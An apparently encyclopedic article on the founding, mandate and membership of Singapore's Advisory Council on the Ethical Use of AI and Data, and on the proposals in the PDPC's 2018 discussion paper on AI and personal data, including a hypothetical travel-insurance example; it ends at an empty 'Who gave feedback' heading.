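# Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data: Founding and Mandate

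## The June 2018 announcement and the council's terms of reference

On 5 June 2018 S. Iswaran, then Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, announced the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, a body of outside advisers on the ethical, legal and policy questions that arise when companies use artificial intelligence (AI) and data. He named V.K. Rajah, a former attorney-general, as its first chairman. Its members included people from technology companies, people from local firms that wanted to use AI, and advocates of consumer and social interests. The council could advise the government and help it write voluntary guidance for companies.

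### The ministry, IMDA and the PDPC

Iswaran's ministry, the Ministry of Communications and Information, is now called the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). MDDI (2024) attributed the change to the government's growing digital work. The council was to advise the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both develops Singapore's information and media industries and regulates telecommunications and media.

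The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) administers the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), the law on how organisations collect, use and disclose data about identifiable people. The ministry created the commission in January 2013 and, according to MCI's *Commission and Advisory Committee to Administer and Advise on Personal Data Protection* (2012), filled it with officials from an earlier agency, the Infocomm Development Authority. Since October 2016, section 5 of the Act, in Singapore Statutes Online's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (2012), has designated IMDA as the PDPC, so the two are legally the same body. Some senior staff held posts under both names. Yeong Zee Kin, the official who explained the council most fully, was an assistant chief executive of IMDA and a deputy commissioner of the PDPC.

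The PDPC and IMDA were legally one organisation, which is easy to miss because official documents usually name them separately. The same organisation therefore wrote the paper that the council was to work from, as the PDPC, and was to receive the council's advice, as IMDA.

### The announcement at Innovfest Unbound

Iswaran made the announcement at Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference that the National University of Singapore's enterprise arm ran with IMDA. Speaking about economic growth, he named three ways to expand the digital economy: new technologies such as AI, better use of data, and stronger international networks (Iswaran, 2018, *Speech by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information*). He brought up the council partway through, while discussing regulation that would encourage innovation.

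The government had already founded AI Singapore, a S$150 million national programme, in May 2017 to bring the country's research institutions together with companies building AI products. Its 100 Experiments scheme paired companies that had a problem to solve with local researchers, and had engaged more than 170 companies by the time of the speech. Two weeks before the conference, the government had also launched its Digital Economy Framework for Action, which aimed to speed up companies' adoption of digital technology, make Singapore more competitive abroad, and build up the information and media sector's skills in technologies such as AI.

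The government was reviewing the PDPA at the same time. One option was to let companies notify people of how they planned to use their data and give them a period to opt out. Another was to accept "legitimate interests" as a ground for collecting, using and disclosing data where the public would benefit significantly. Either change would have loosened the Act's general requirement of consent, and Iswaran said that companies would have to accept robust accountability measures in return. He presented the review and the AI measures as parts of one "progressive" approach to regulation. The government thus announced the council alongside a proposal to give companies more room to use personal data, which helps to explain why there is so much about consumers' trust in the council's mandate.

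### How the three initiatives fitted together

IMDA's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), issued with the speech, describes the council as one of three "interlinked" initiatives. The others were a PDPC discussion paper on AI and personal data, and a five-year research programme at Singapore Management University (SMU).

The paper, which was to come first, offered common definitions and a draft governance framework for companies, and the council would use it to frame its deliberations. Seven weeks later, the head of the PDPC said in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC* (Tan, 2018) that the PDPC would work with the council to turn the paper into a model framework "in the coming months". Meanwhile, the university would do the slower scholarly work and pass it to the council, the government and industry.

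The PDPC may not have written its paper with a council in mind. PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) does not mention the council, and ends by inviting organisations and trade associations to adapt the framework themselves. The paper is dated 5 June, but the PDPC's online notice of it, *Discussion Paper on AI and Personal Data Now Available* (2018), is dated 4 June, a day before the minister spoke. The link between the paper and the council comes from IMDA's fact sheet and from the officials who later explained the scheme.

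The research programme was the oldest of the three. OpenGov Asia reported that IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a state funder of science, opened the call for proposals on 5 January 2018, five months before the council was announced. SMU's law school won the grant of S$4.5 million, the school's largest ever according to SMU (2018). The funders wanted new thinking on AI and data policy, research that would inform Singapore's own rules, and a reputation for the country as a "global thought leader" in the field. In September the university opened a Centre for AI and Data Governance to run the programme. SMU (2018) listed eight projects at the launch, on subjects including trust in AI, the future of the labour force, self-driving vehicles, financial technology and intellectual property.

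Tan called this an independent research centre. It was independent in that academics ran it, but IMDA partly funded it. Undated slides by Yeong, in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore*, also list IMDA on the programme's executive committee, alongside the National Research Foundation, AI Singapore and SMU.

A division of labour between the council and the centre became visible in January 2019, when the PDPC published the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), voluntary guidance that grew out of its paper. The framework covers what a company can do internally. It leaves legal liability, intellectual property and the effects of AI on jobs and competition to the SMU centre "or other relevant forums".

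Yeong's slides also show a fourth body, the Regulators Roundtable on AI Governance, which neither the minister's speech nor the fact sheet mentions. Its members, sector regulators and other public agencies, would share experience, agree on common principles across sectors and, "where necessary", coordinate regulation in each sector. In the diagram, the council provides the views of industry and consumers, and the roundtable provides those of the regulators.

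Any binding rules on AI would come from agencies that already had legal powers over banks, hospitals or transport, rather than from the council. Those agencies had their own forum, the roundtable, which did not include company representatives. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, had already helped with the discussion paper, and a committee it ran with the financial industry was going to use the paper in its own work on AI and data analytics.

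### What the council was asked to do

The closest thing to formal terms of reference, the official statement of what a body is for, appears in an interview. Yeong gave it to the news service of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, shortly after the announcement. In ITU News' *How Singapore aims to ensure consumer trust in Artificial Intelligence*, he said that the minister had appointed the council for two purposes:

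- to advise the government on "legal/ethical, policy and governance issues" arising from the private sector's use of data-driven technologies;
- to support the government by giving businesses general guidance, so that they could minimise "legal/ethical and sustainability risks" and reduce any harm to consumers from those technologies.

The first purpose relates to the government and the second to companies. The term "data-driven technologies" appears in both. It is broader than AI and matches the "and Data" in the council's name.

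IMDA's fact sheet is more concrete and lists three tasks for the council in assisting IMDA. The council was to talk to companies' ethics boards about issues arising from their use of AI and data, and to consumer advocates about what consumers expected and would accept. It was to make the "private capital community", meaning investors, more aware of the need to weigh ethics before investing in businesses that develop or adopt AI. And it was to set up two panels of experts. Beyond these tasks, the council would help the government develop ethics standards and reference frameworks and publish voluntary guidelines and codes of practice for industry.

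The approach to investors is the most unusual item. Regulators normally act on the companies that use a technology, but the government also hoped to influence those companies through their investors, again without compelling anyone.

Officials restated the mandate several times over the following months, and the versions differ.

| Task | Iswaran, speech, 5 June | IMDA, fact sheet, 5 June | ITU News, Yeong interview | IMDA, release, 30 August | Yeong, slides |
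|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage company ethics boards and consumer advocates | Yes | Yes | Industry and consumers in general | Yes | Industry and consumers in general |
| Engage investors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Set up two expert panels | No | Yes | No | Access to experts only | No |
| Help with frameworks and voluntary codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advise on whether regulation or new law is needed | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
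| Guide the SMU research programme | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of the differences between the speech and the fact sheet exist only because the speech is condensed. The minister had no reason to describe the arrangements for expert panels in a conference speech, and the two texts otherwise agree almost word for word.

The accounts in the row on regulation differ. On 5 June the government spoke only of voluntary measures. In the interview Yeong called legislation premature, because AI was at an early stage and law could stifle it, but he added that the council's discussions would inform the government on "any need for future regulation". His slides list recommendations on issues that may require regulatory or legislative intervention among the council's roles. The OECD, which keeps a catalogue of national AI policies, describes the council's purpose in similar terms. These accounts can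 all be true, because the council's guidance to companies was voluntary, while its advice to the government could in principle have included advice to pass a law. Since Yeong ran the division responsible for this work, his account of the mandate deserves more weight than the speech's omission of legislation.

Descriptions of the council's relationship with the university also changed. In June officials said that the research programme would support the council. In Yeong's slides the council gives "insight and guidance" to the programme, and MCI (2020) told Parliament the same in February 2020, so each evidently influenced the other.

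It is unclear whether the council was meant to publish discussion papers, guidelines and codes itself or to help the government do so. Yeong told his interviewer that the council was expected to publish them, but the fact sheet can be read either way. In practice, the government published at least the main document, the Model Framework of 2019, which the PDPC issued under its own name with the council's advice.

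### The two expert panels

In the June fact sheet, IMDA promised a Legal and Technical Expert Panel to support the council and a Panel of International Experts to give it "global perspectives". By the end of August, the plan was looser but covered a wider range of expertise. In the release announcing the full membership, IMDA (2018) no longer used the word "panel". It said that a secretariat would support the council, which would be able to "tap on" technical, legal, ethics and international experts, as well as representatives of consumers and civil society.

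The panels were probably never set up. IMDA's release on the council's first meeting, *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use*, does not mention them, and neither does the ministry's 2020 account to Parliament of the council's work. In July 2019, more than a year after the announcement, the director of the SMU centre described Singapore's approach to an audience in Tokyo. His text, *How to address the AI Governance discussion* (Remolina and Seah, 2019), still states that the council could call on experts in the future, in the same words IMDA had used in August 2018. The centre worked closely with the council, so its director would have had good reason to mention the panels if they had been meeting. The council may still have consulted individual experts informally.

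The SMU centre's Expert Panel was separate from the two panels that IMDA promised the council. SMU announced it as the centre's own on 5 June, the same day that IMDA promised the other two, and said it would bring know-how and connections to the centre. In September 2018 SMU named the panel's sixteen members, who included law professors from Harvard, Leiden, Ottawa and the London School of Economics, lawyers from private practice, Microsoft executives and two senior Singapore officials. That is roughly the mix of legal, technical and international expertise that IMDA had promised the council. The SMU panel may have made separate panels for the council seem unnecessary, though no official said so.

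### The limits of the mandate

The council's remit covered only the private sector. This limit is explicit in the first of its two purposes and in the fact sheet's phrase "private sector use of AI and data". The remit did not include how ministries, the police or public hospitals used AI. Separately, section 4 of the PDPA exempts public agencies from its data protection duties, so neither those duties nor the council's remit covered the government's own use of AI.

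The minister appointed the council. The announcements of June and August 2018 give no length of term and no procedure for removing or replacing members, and they cite no statute. The missing statute is significant because public bodies in Singapore that have powers normally get them from an Act. IMDA's own roles, for example, are based on an Act that Parliament passed in 2016, according to IMDA's *Acts and Regulations*.

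The council was almost certainly an administrative body, which a minister could set up, reshape or let lapse without going to Parliament. Section 7 of the PDPA allows the minister to appoint committees to advise the PDPC on its functions under the Act, and because IMDA is the PDPC, a council advising IMDA could conceivably have been one of them. But those functions concern data protection, whereas the council's remit included the ethics of AI generally and even the decisions of investors. When the government does appoint a committee under section 7, it also says so. The Data Protection Advisory Committee began work under that section in January 2013, with eight members and a two-year term, and PDPC's *Advisory Committee* describes the committee for 2021–2022 as "appointed under the PDPA". The announcements of the council contain no such phrase.

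In practice, the two bodies differed less than their legal status suggests. The older committee had a statutory basis but no power over the regulator. Under the Act, the PDPC may consult a committee appointed under section 7 but "shall not be bound by such consultation".

Neither body had any power over companies. The council's terms of reference gave it no power to demand documents, hear complaints, examine a particular AI system or penalise anyone. Under the PDPA, the PDPC and its inspectors can investigate, and the PDPC can issue directions to an organisation that breaks the Act. A consumer who believed that an algorithm had treated them unfairly could go to the PDPC if the matter involved misuse of personal data, and the PDPC would apply the Act and not the voluntary guidance.

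According to the OECD's entry, last updated in July 2024, the council reported to the ministry and its reports were not publicly available. Outsiders could read the guidance that the government published with the council's help, but they could not compare it with the members' recommendations.

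## Who sat on the council and why the government wanted industry involved

Iswaran's *Speech at the Innovfest Unbound 2018* (2018) named only one member of the council, V.K. Rajah, who had accepted the government's invitation to chair it. Iswaran named the other ten on 30 August in his *Speech at AI Singapore's 1st Year Anniversary Event* (2018). IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council* (2018), released the same day, gives only one reason for choosing the members, "their ability to contribute to the Advisory Council's objectives". It mentions no nominations by trade associations, universities or consumer groups, so the ministry and its agencies probably picked the members themselves.

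### The eleven members

The official annex, IMDA's *Council Members of the Advisory Council*, lists names and affiliations without dividing the members into groups. Sorted by affiliation, they were:

| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| International technology companies | Jenni Aldrich, Asia Pacific vice president of legal, Google; Andreas Ebert, worldwide national technology officer, Microsoft; Sara Yu Siying, vice president and deputy general counsel, Alibaba | 3 |
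| Banking and investment | Piyush Gupta, chief executive, DBS; Chia Song Hwee, president and chief operating officer, Temasek International; Amit Anand, co-founder and managing partner, Jungle Ventures | 3 |
| Smaller firms | Chen Wei, chief operating officer, Social Credits; Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa, founder, Parrot Social | 2 |
| Academic and public-sector figures | Chan Heng Chee, chairman of the Singapore University of Technology and Design's Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities; Peter Ho, chairman, National Supercomputing Centre Steering Committee | 2 |
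| Chairman | V.K. Rajah, senior counsel, Essex Court Chambers Duxton | 1 |

Eight of the eleven members came from companies. One of the eight, Chia, is a borderline case because Singapore's government owns Chia's company, the investment firm Temasek. Not counting Chia, company executives still held seven seats, a majority.

Two of the three people from international technology companies, Aldrich and Yu, were in-house lawyers, which suited a council whose guidance would deal largely with companies' internal procedures. The annex lists no affiliations with computer science or philosophy departments, and the council was to call on outsiders for technical and ethical expertise. The council also had two investors, from Temasek and the venture capital firm Jungle Ventures, although the minister's outline in June had mentioned only technology companies, users of AI, and people with a consumer or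 social perspective. The investors were obvious choices for the task of persuading other investors to consider ethics.

No council member is listed as affiliated with a ministry or regulator, and the closest to a government post is Ho's at the supercomputing centre. Asia Society therefore overstates the government's presence when it describes the council as made up of government and private-sector representatives.

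### The official case for involving industry

Two officials made the case for the council before its full membership was public. Yeong did so in an interview with ITU News, and Tan (2018) in *Keynote Speech at the IAPP Asia Privacy Forum 2018*, given to data protection professionals on 23 July. Several of their sentences are almost identical, so the two statements should count as one official position rather than two independent views.

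Both men wanted to give companies room to experiment because AI technology was still developing and, more importantly in their view, businesses had "only just begun to explore" what they could do with it.

They therefore thought strict rules would be premature and could stifle innovation. Yeong was referring to AI legislation, and Tan to stringent data protection laws, which he said might give a country a reputation for empowering consumers but make it less friendly to business. Neither gave an example of a law that had held AI back.

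Tan then described the opposite danger, that if the data protection authority stayed silent, the public might not trust new technology and might be slow to adopt it. On this view, inaction has an economic cost too. Yeong argued that responsible use of AI would create trust, which would make consumers willing to use AI products. He also wanted to discuss ethical problems early instead of dealing with them after the fact.

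Tan's "viable middle ground" was to issue guidance that left companies room to explore, and to have companies and consumers help shape it. He called the council a "barometer of business needs and ground sentiments", the latter meaning what ordinary people felt. He cited a McKinsey estimate that companies worldwide had invested US$26–39 billion in AI in 2016, about three-quarters of it (US$20–30 billion) by the technology giants. Tan did not say so, but a regulator that wanted to know where AI was heading had good reason to ask those firms.

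In August Iswaran also said that Singapore, a small country, could not and should not try to match the scale of American and Chinese investment, and had to choose areas where it could get the best returns. He listed talent first and trust second. He counted Alibaba among the companies with deep AI expertise that were thriving in Singapore, and later in the same speech named one of its executives to the council.

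These reasons explain why the government should listen to companies, but they explain less well why executives should hold most of the seats, since a regulator can hear from Google or DBS through an ordinary consultation. Part of the reason may be that voluntary guidance has an effect only if companies adopt it, and they may do so more readily when the head of a leading bank has helped to shape it. Neither Yeong nor Tan put it that way in 2018, but in February 2020 MCI told Parliament that the council's outreach included encouraging companies to adopt the Model Framework.

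Mahapatra (2025) argues in *Ethical Governance of AI and the Prevention of Digital Authoritarianism* that setting regulation against innovation hands "a narrative victory" to the big technology companies. She thinks overregulation does damage, but regulation as such does not. This criticism applies only partly to the Singapore officials. Tan treated a lack of guidance as a problem in its own right, and MCI (2020) pointed out, in answer to a question from the member of Parliament Leon Perera, that companies using AI still had to obey existing laws on safety, data protection and fair competition.

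Their argument is weaker on timing, because neither Yeong nor Tan said how mature AI would have to be before legislation made sense. In its answer to Perera in March 2020, MCI still called the technology "nascent" and had no immediate plans for new laws.

### The label "industry-led"

Later descriptions often call the council "industry-led", but the term does not appear in the minister's June 2018 speech, IMDA's fact sheet, or the speech and release of 30 August. Digital Watch's *Singapore launches AI governance and ethics initiatives*, a summary of the June announcement, uses "multistakeholder" instead.

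IMDA was calling the council "international and industry-led" by 9 April 2019, when Singapore's AI governance work won a prize at the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations forum. IMDA's release, *Singapore wins international award for its artificial intelligence governance and ethics initiatives* (2019), includes the council in the prize-winning work under that description, and the annex, *Background on Singapore's AI approach* (2019), uses the same words. Three months later the director of the SMU centre repeated them in Tokyo, in the speech by Remolina and Seah, whose list of the winning initiatives follows IMDA's release almost word for word. The speech is therefore poor evidence that independent scholars judged the council to be led by industry, because it repeats government publicity and IMDA helped to fund the centre.

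Officials did not use the label consistently either. A month after collecting the prize in Geneva, Yeong (2019) described the council without the label in *Keynote Speech at 2nd Singapore-Nanjing International AI Forum on Smart Cities*, saying it brought together leaders in AI technology, advocates of social and consumer interests, and companies that deploy AI.

It is unclear in what sense industry could have led the council. Its chair, Rajah, was a former attorney-general working in legal practice rather than in industry, and the minister appointed the members. The council's starting text came from the PDPC, and its advice went to the government. The August release mentions a secretariat without identifying its staff, though IMDA, which the council was to "advise and work with", is the likeliest provider. The OECD entry records no private funding for the council.

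The label is accurate for the membership, since company executives were in the majority. Remolina and Seah also describe a partnership in which government and industry work out measures together, companies try them, and the government learns from the results. They call Singapore a "pro-business jurisdiction" and regard this as a strength. Mahapatra, writing about Singapore's AI governance as a whole, calls it government-led. The council best fits the description in *Hungary and AI* (2025) of a government-convened panel of several kinds of stakeholders, including industry leaders.

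### Who spoke for consumers

Officials promised from the beginning that consumers would have a voice on the council, but their wording varied. In his June speech the minister spoke of members who could "provide consumers' and societal perspectives". IMDA's fact sheet of the same day referred to "representatives for consumer interest". By 30 August the wording was "advocates of social and consumer interests" in the release and "advocates of consumer interests" in the speech. This matters because a representative normally answers to the people represented, while almost anyone can offer a perspective.

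None of these documents identifies the advocates. The August release divides the members into international leaders in AI (it names Google, Microsoft and Alibaba), leaders of local companies keen to use AI, and the advocates. If the five people from DBS, Temasek, Jungle Ventures, Social Credits and Parrot Social were the local business leaders, only Chan, Ho and Rajah remain as possible advocates. Chan, who chaired a university centre on cities, could plausibly have offered a social perspective. This is a deduction from the list, and no official confirmed it.

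Mustafa is the other candidate because her company, Parrot Social, studies consumers, though it does so for businesses. WEConnect International's profile *Hamidah Mustafa*, published years after her appointment, describes a "consumer intelligence" firm that uses AI to help companies research markets, divide up their audiences and win more customers. Someone in that business may know a great deal about what consumers think, but that is different from defending their interests against the companies that sell to them.

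Nobody sat on the council on behalf of a consumer body. The annex lists no member as affiliated with the Consumers Association of Singapore, the country's main consumer group, or with any other consumer organisation. It does not give members' full careers, so a member may have done consumer work elsewhere.

Officials seem to have expected consumer groups to give the council their views from outside. The council could call on outside consumer representatives, and Yeong said in Nanjing that feedback from industry and consumer groups went to the council, which then gave its advice. After the first meeting, Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, thanked a "diverse transnational mix" of members. In IMDA's *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council*, he named technology giants, companies large and small, users, academia and government. He did not mention consumer advocates, although IMDA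 listed them among the members in the same release.

An exchange in Parliament shows a similar gap. In February 2020, Murali Pillai asked about the council as a body for the ethical use of data that companies obtain without people's specific knowledge or consent. MCI replied mostly by describing help for companies. It said the council had "obtained industry views" for the Model Framework and engaged "the community", but it mentioned no consumer views on the framework.

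Scholars at the time were asking who was represented in AI ethics bodies generally. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a global survey, asks whether civil society groups are really heard, whether they represent the public, and whether the work is "largely a technocratic exercise". The SMU speech, though otherwise admiring, ends with a challenge about who takes part in shaping a data-driven economy. It gives the example of the government's open data portal, which large corporations have far more skill and money to exploit than citizens or civil society groups do. The same imbalance would affect a council that invites comments on technical guidance.

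### The conflict of interest

The companies on the council had a stake in its advice, which was meant for companies like them. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba sell AI products, and Parrot Social's business is data about what people think and buy. The objection that they were advising on rules for their own products is inferred from the member list, but research on other countries lends it support. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a study of the European Union, the United States, Britain and China, finds that industry has significant influence on AI policy, particularly in new areas without established guidelines. AI was such an area in Singapore in 2018. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, notes that none of the guidelines it examined raises the issue of public-private partnerships or industry-funded research.

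The guidance was voluntary, so a company that disliked a recommendation could ignore it and had little need to weaken it. The conflict of interest was sharper over legislation, because the council's discussions were also meant to inform any future regulation, and most participants worked for companies that such regulation would bind. But Yeong and Tan had both argued for restraint before Iswaran announced the ten other members, so the appointments are better evidence that the government chose advisers who were likely to agree with it than that those advisers talked it out of a law.

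Some members' employers had other ties to the government's AI work. In the speech that named Ebert, Iswaran also announced AI for Everyone, a free introductory course for 10,000 people that AI Singapore would run with Microsoft, Intel and IMDA. Microsoft executives also sat on the SMU centre's expert panel. According to Marketing-Interactive, DBS, Google and Microsoft were among more than 60 organisations that contributed to a self-assessment guide for companies in 2020, and MCI credited the council with "valuable input" to the same guide. These companies could therefore influence the guide both directly and through the council. The announcements of June and August 2018 mention no procedure for members to declare interests or withdraw from a discussion, though the council may have had one internally.

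One reply to the objection is that people who build and deploy AI know things that a regulator does not, and guidance written without them might be unworkable. This is a good reason to include some company members, but it does not show how many were needed or explain why no consumer organisation had a seat.

Officials could also point to wide consultation. Iswaran promised that the council would seek views from businesses, trade associations and consumers, and at its first meeting the members asked for broader consultation on the draft framework. In IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework*, Rajah said the council looked forward to reviewing the public's comments and proposing improvements. Outsiders could therefore criticise the text, but a council with a majority of company executives would advise on which criticisms to accept.

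The strongest reply is that the council only advised, while the government kept the power to decide and the PDPC published the framework under its own name. How well this protected consumers depends on how far the government's interests differed from the companies'. IMDA regulated part of the industry but was also trying to make Singapore a leading hub for AI. Mahapatra notes that Microsoft and Google work closely with the government on projects involving large investments.

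## What the PDPC discussion paper proposed

The council had a sixteen-page paper to work from, which the PDPC called a preliminary analysis. In it, the PDPC proposed a framework for discussing the ethics, governance and consumer protection issues that arise when companies sell or use AI. It hoped that companies and trade bodies would turn the framework into voluntary codes of practice. A data protection regulator took up the subject partly because Singapore's economy is built on services, so most AI was likely to be used in systems that process personal data.

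The PDPC described the framework as "accountability-based", meaning that a company should be able to account for its decisions to a regulator, the person affected or anyone else with a stake in them. Much of the record-keeping in the paper serves that aim. IMDA called the paper a "living document", and on the web page for PDPC's *Discussion Paper Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data*, readers were invited to email comments or take part in the council's discussions.

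### Light-touch rules and a market in three parts

The PDPC wanted AI governance to be "light-touch", so that premature rules would not distort the technology's development. It also wanted governance to be technology-neutral, so that the same guidance would apply to programs that follow hand-written rules and programs that learn from data. The framework was to be a baseline for every sector, and sectors could add stricter standards.

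The paper is less consistent about how firm that baseline should be. The PDPC wrote that policies and regulations could promote explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centricity as "clear baseline requirements", yet the paper let companies adopt the framework in full or in part. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in a client update carried by Conventus Law (2018), noted that the paper imposed nothing binding but gave companies an idea of where regulation might later affect them.

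The PDPC divided the market into three groups. AI developers make software and devices that use AI, including components that go into other companies' products. User companies sell devices with AI features or use AI in their operations, for example to process loan applications or run a ride-hailing app. The third group is consumers, who also provide data for the models, according to the PDPC's short primer *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2018).

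The division matters because the developer knows how a model works, while the user company deals with the customer and makes the decision. The PDPC therefore asked developers to design their products so that user companies could explain them. Baker McKenzie concluded that the framework's obligations applied mainly to these two groups.

The PDPC left open who should pay when an AI system causes harm, saying only that some of the practices it recommended would probably help in managing disputes and preserving evidence. IMDA returned to part of the question in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which deals with systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. Most of the lawyers and other experts it convened thought that contract and negligence law could cover many cases, but they expected claimants, especially consumers, to have great difficulty proving fault when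 several companies had built and run a system. IMDA again made no specific policy recommendations.

### The two principles

The first principle is that decisions made by AI, or with its help, should be explainable, transparent and fair. A decision is explainable if the company can tell the people concerned, in non-technical terms, how the algorithm and the data produced it. Transparency means consumers know how and when companies use AI in decisions about them. Fairness requires companies to avoid unintentional discrimination, for instance by monitoring a system's decisions for signs of it. The PDPC presented much of this as questions for discussion. It asked which practices would prevent such discrimination, and did not claim to have a full answer.

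The second principle is that AI systems, robots and decisions should be human-centric, meaning that companies should design them around the individual customer. Decisions should bring people some benefit and should not cause foreseeable physical, psychological, emotional or economic harm. Where harm is necessary "when weighed against the greater good", the company should at least minimise it, a qualification the PDPC adapted from UNICEF's humanitarian principles. The paper does not specify who should weigh the harm, so under a voluntary framework the company would do it. The PDPC also argued for the principle on commercial grounds, since consumers do not trust organisations that they think have harmed them.

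### When a system cannot be explained

The PDPC accepted that companies could not explain how some systems work, such as neural networks. These learn from data by adjusting very large numbers of internal values, which seldom correspond to reasons a person could follow. A company using such a system should at least be able to verify that it performs as expected and stays within the technical and ethical limits set for it. The PDPC suggested using methods from ordinary software engineering, such as testing a system before release, monitoring it while it runs and proving mathematically that it meets its specification. Human oversight is usually a core part of this verification.

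Verification helps the company more than the customer. A bank may confirm that its model approves sound loans at the expected rate and still be unable to tell a rejected applicant what counted against them. The PDPC asked whether verification could be "equally effective" and left the question open. Seven months later, in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, it was more cautious about a related fallback. It suggested that companies unable to explain a model could document that the model gives consistent results, but warned that this was "not an equivalent alternative to explainability".

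### The four stages

A company begins by deciding what its governance should achieve. The PDPC proposed three objectives: explaining or verifying the system, handling data accountably, and communicating openly with others in the market. Accountable handling includes knowing the data's lineage, meaning where it came from, how it was collected and how it has moved since. The PDPC separated this from the duty to avoid unfair or unlawful decisions, because a company can discriminate even with accurate data.

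**Internal governance.** The company then assigns responsibility for the system and assesses its risks, covering the expected results and the worst case. It keeps a provenance record of its data so that it can trace errors to their source. Developers could also give each training dataset a "veracity score" for its accuracy, to help them choose between models.

Two further measures, repeatability and traceability, concern the system's behaviour. A repeatable system makes the same decision whenever the circumstances are the same, and a company whose system does not should plan how to identify and handle the exceptions. Traceability means that the company can reconstruct how the system reached a decision, using an audit trail or a recorder that captures all incoming data. The PDPC also discussed audits of the algorithm itself but did not recommend them for everyone, noting that they require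 expertise and may expose a developer's trade secrets.

Finally, the company tunes the model, updating it as the data or conditions change. A model developed in a stable setting can become unreliable in a fast-changing one, so the PDPC recommended active monitoring as well as periodic reviews.

**Consumer relations.** At this stage the company decides what to tell customers and what they can do about a decision. It considers disclosing that it uses AI, and explaining either the system in general or a particular decision. It also considers letting customers opt out, give feedback, correct their data, and have decisions reviewed on request. The PDPC thought a right to ask for a review could be reasonable where a decision was fully automated. It also asked whether companies should tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

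**The human's part in the decision.** The last stage offers three approaches, which the PDPC adapted from a 2014 law review article by Citron and Pasquale on automated scoring:

- *Human-in-the-loop:* the system suggests one or more options, and a person makes the final decision. An employee might receive options tailored to the case at hand.
- *Human-over-the-loop:* a person has already made a choice, and the system suggests ways of carrying it out. A driver enters a destination, for example, and a navigation system proposes routes.
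- *Human-out-of-the-loop:* the system decides automatically, based on a predetermined set of scenarios. A cleaning robot plans its own path around areas that people have marked as off limits.

The paper's definition of human-over-the-loop is hard to apply to the decisions that concerned the PDPC most. The driver in its navigation example is a customer choosing for themselves, whereas a bank or an insurer makes decisions about other people. In January 2019 the PDPC redefined the term to mean that a person can adjust the settings while the algorithm runs, but it kept the navigation example.

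A company chooses between the approaches using a matrix of how likely a decision is to harm the customer and how severe the harm would be. The Model Framework sets out the four combinations of high and low. If both probability and severity are high, the 2018 paper suggests keeping a human in the loop. When both are low, the Model Framework gives the example of an online shop that recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave the human out of the loop.

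The Model Framework says that what counts as harm, and how to calculate its probability and severity, depend on the context and the sector. Two insurers applying the matrix to the same product could therefore reach different answers.

This stage comes last, but its result affects the earlier ones because the PDPC expected companies to adjust their internal controls and customer measures to the approach they chose. A company would therefore benefit from making at least a rough assessment of harm before starting the other stages.

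### A worked example: travel insurance

The PDPC mentioned automated approval of travel insurance only briefly, as a way to make decisions consistent while allowing for real differences between applicants. The details below are hypothetical and show how the four stages would work.

Suppose an insurer sells single-trip travel policies online and buys a model from a software firm. The model uses the applicant's age, destination, length of trip and declared medical conditions to approve or refuse cover. The software firm is the AI developer and the insurer is the user company.

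The insurer first sets its objectives. It asks the software firm whether the model's decisions can be explained to applicants. If they cannot, it verifies the model by running it on several thousand past applications and comparing the results with those of its own underwriters, the staff who assess risks. It also finds out where the training data came from. If the data contains few travellers over 75, the model's decisions about them may be poor.

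For its internal governance, the insurer makes the head of underwriting responsible for the model. In its risk assessment, the insurer identifies the worst case as a wrongly refused customer who travels anyway and faces a large hospital bill. Staff submit identical applications on different days to test repeatability, and the system logs the data and model version behind each decision. When a new disease changes the risk of travelling to a region, the insurer updates the model.

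The insurer then tells applicants on its website that software assesses their applications. A refused applicant learns which factor mattered most, can correct a mistyped date of birth, and can ask an underwriter to review the decision. Anyone who does not want an automated decision can apply by telephone.

Lastly, the insurer estimates the harm. Most refused applicants can try another company, which suggests low severity. The Model Framework also lists automated approval of online travel insurance as a use that may pose less risk to individuals than algorithmic trading services for sophisticated investors. On that basis, the insurer could leave humans out of the loop. But a refusal could be serious for someone with a heart condition and few other insurers to try. The insurer might therefore let the system approve applications on its own but send every proposed refusal to an underwriter.

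### Weaknesses in the proposal

The insurer in this example is unusually conscientious. The PDPC presented its measures as options, most of them introduced with "organisations should consider". A real insurer could keep the audit trail, drop the explanation and the review, and still say that it had used the framework. The paper does not provide for any check by someone outside the company.

The PDPC accommodated business in its approach to opt-outs. It conceded that letting customers refuse a fully automated process could reduce efficiency, might not be technically feasible, or could make the process "commercially uncompetitive". It still asked companies to consider an opt-out, particularly where a decision could significantly affect the individual. Its main argument was the value of consumers' trust, so a company that expected to keep that trust anyway would have little reason to offer an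 opt-out.

The PDPC's most questionable advice was that if a human remained in charge of a decision, a company might decide there was no need to give customers "too much information about its internal processes", since the decision was not automated. It gave this advice for cases where harm is both likely and severe, when customers have the most reason to want information. An underwriter who accepts nearly every suggestion from a model makes the decision in name only, and a customer who knows little about the process cannot tell that this is happening. The PDPC separately suggested that companies disclose AI even when it only assists a person. A company could follow both suggestions by disclosing that it uses a model but saying little about how, which would still leave the customer with little to challenge.

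### Who gave feedback

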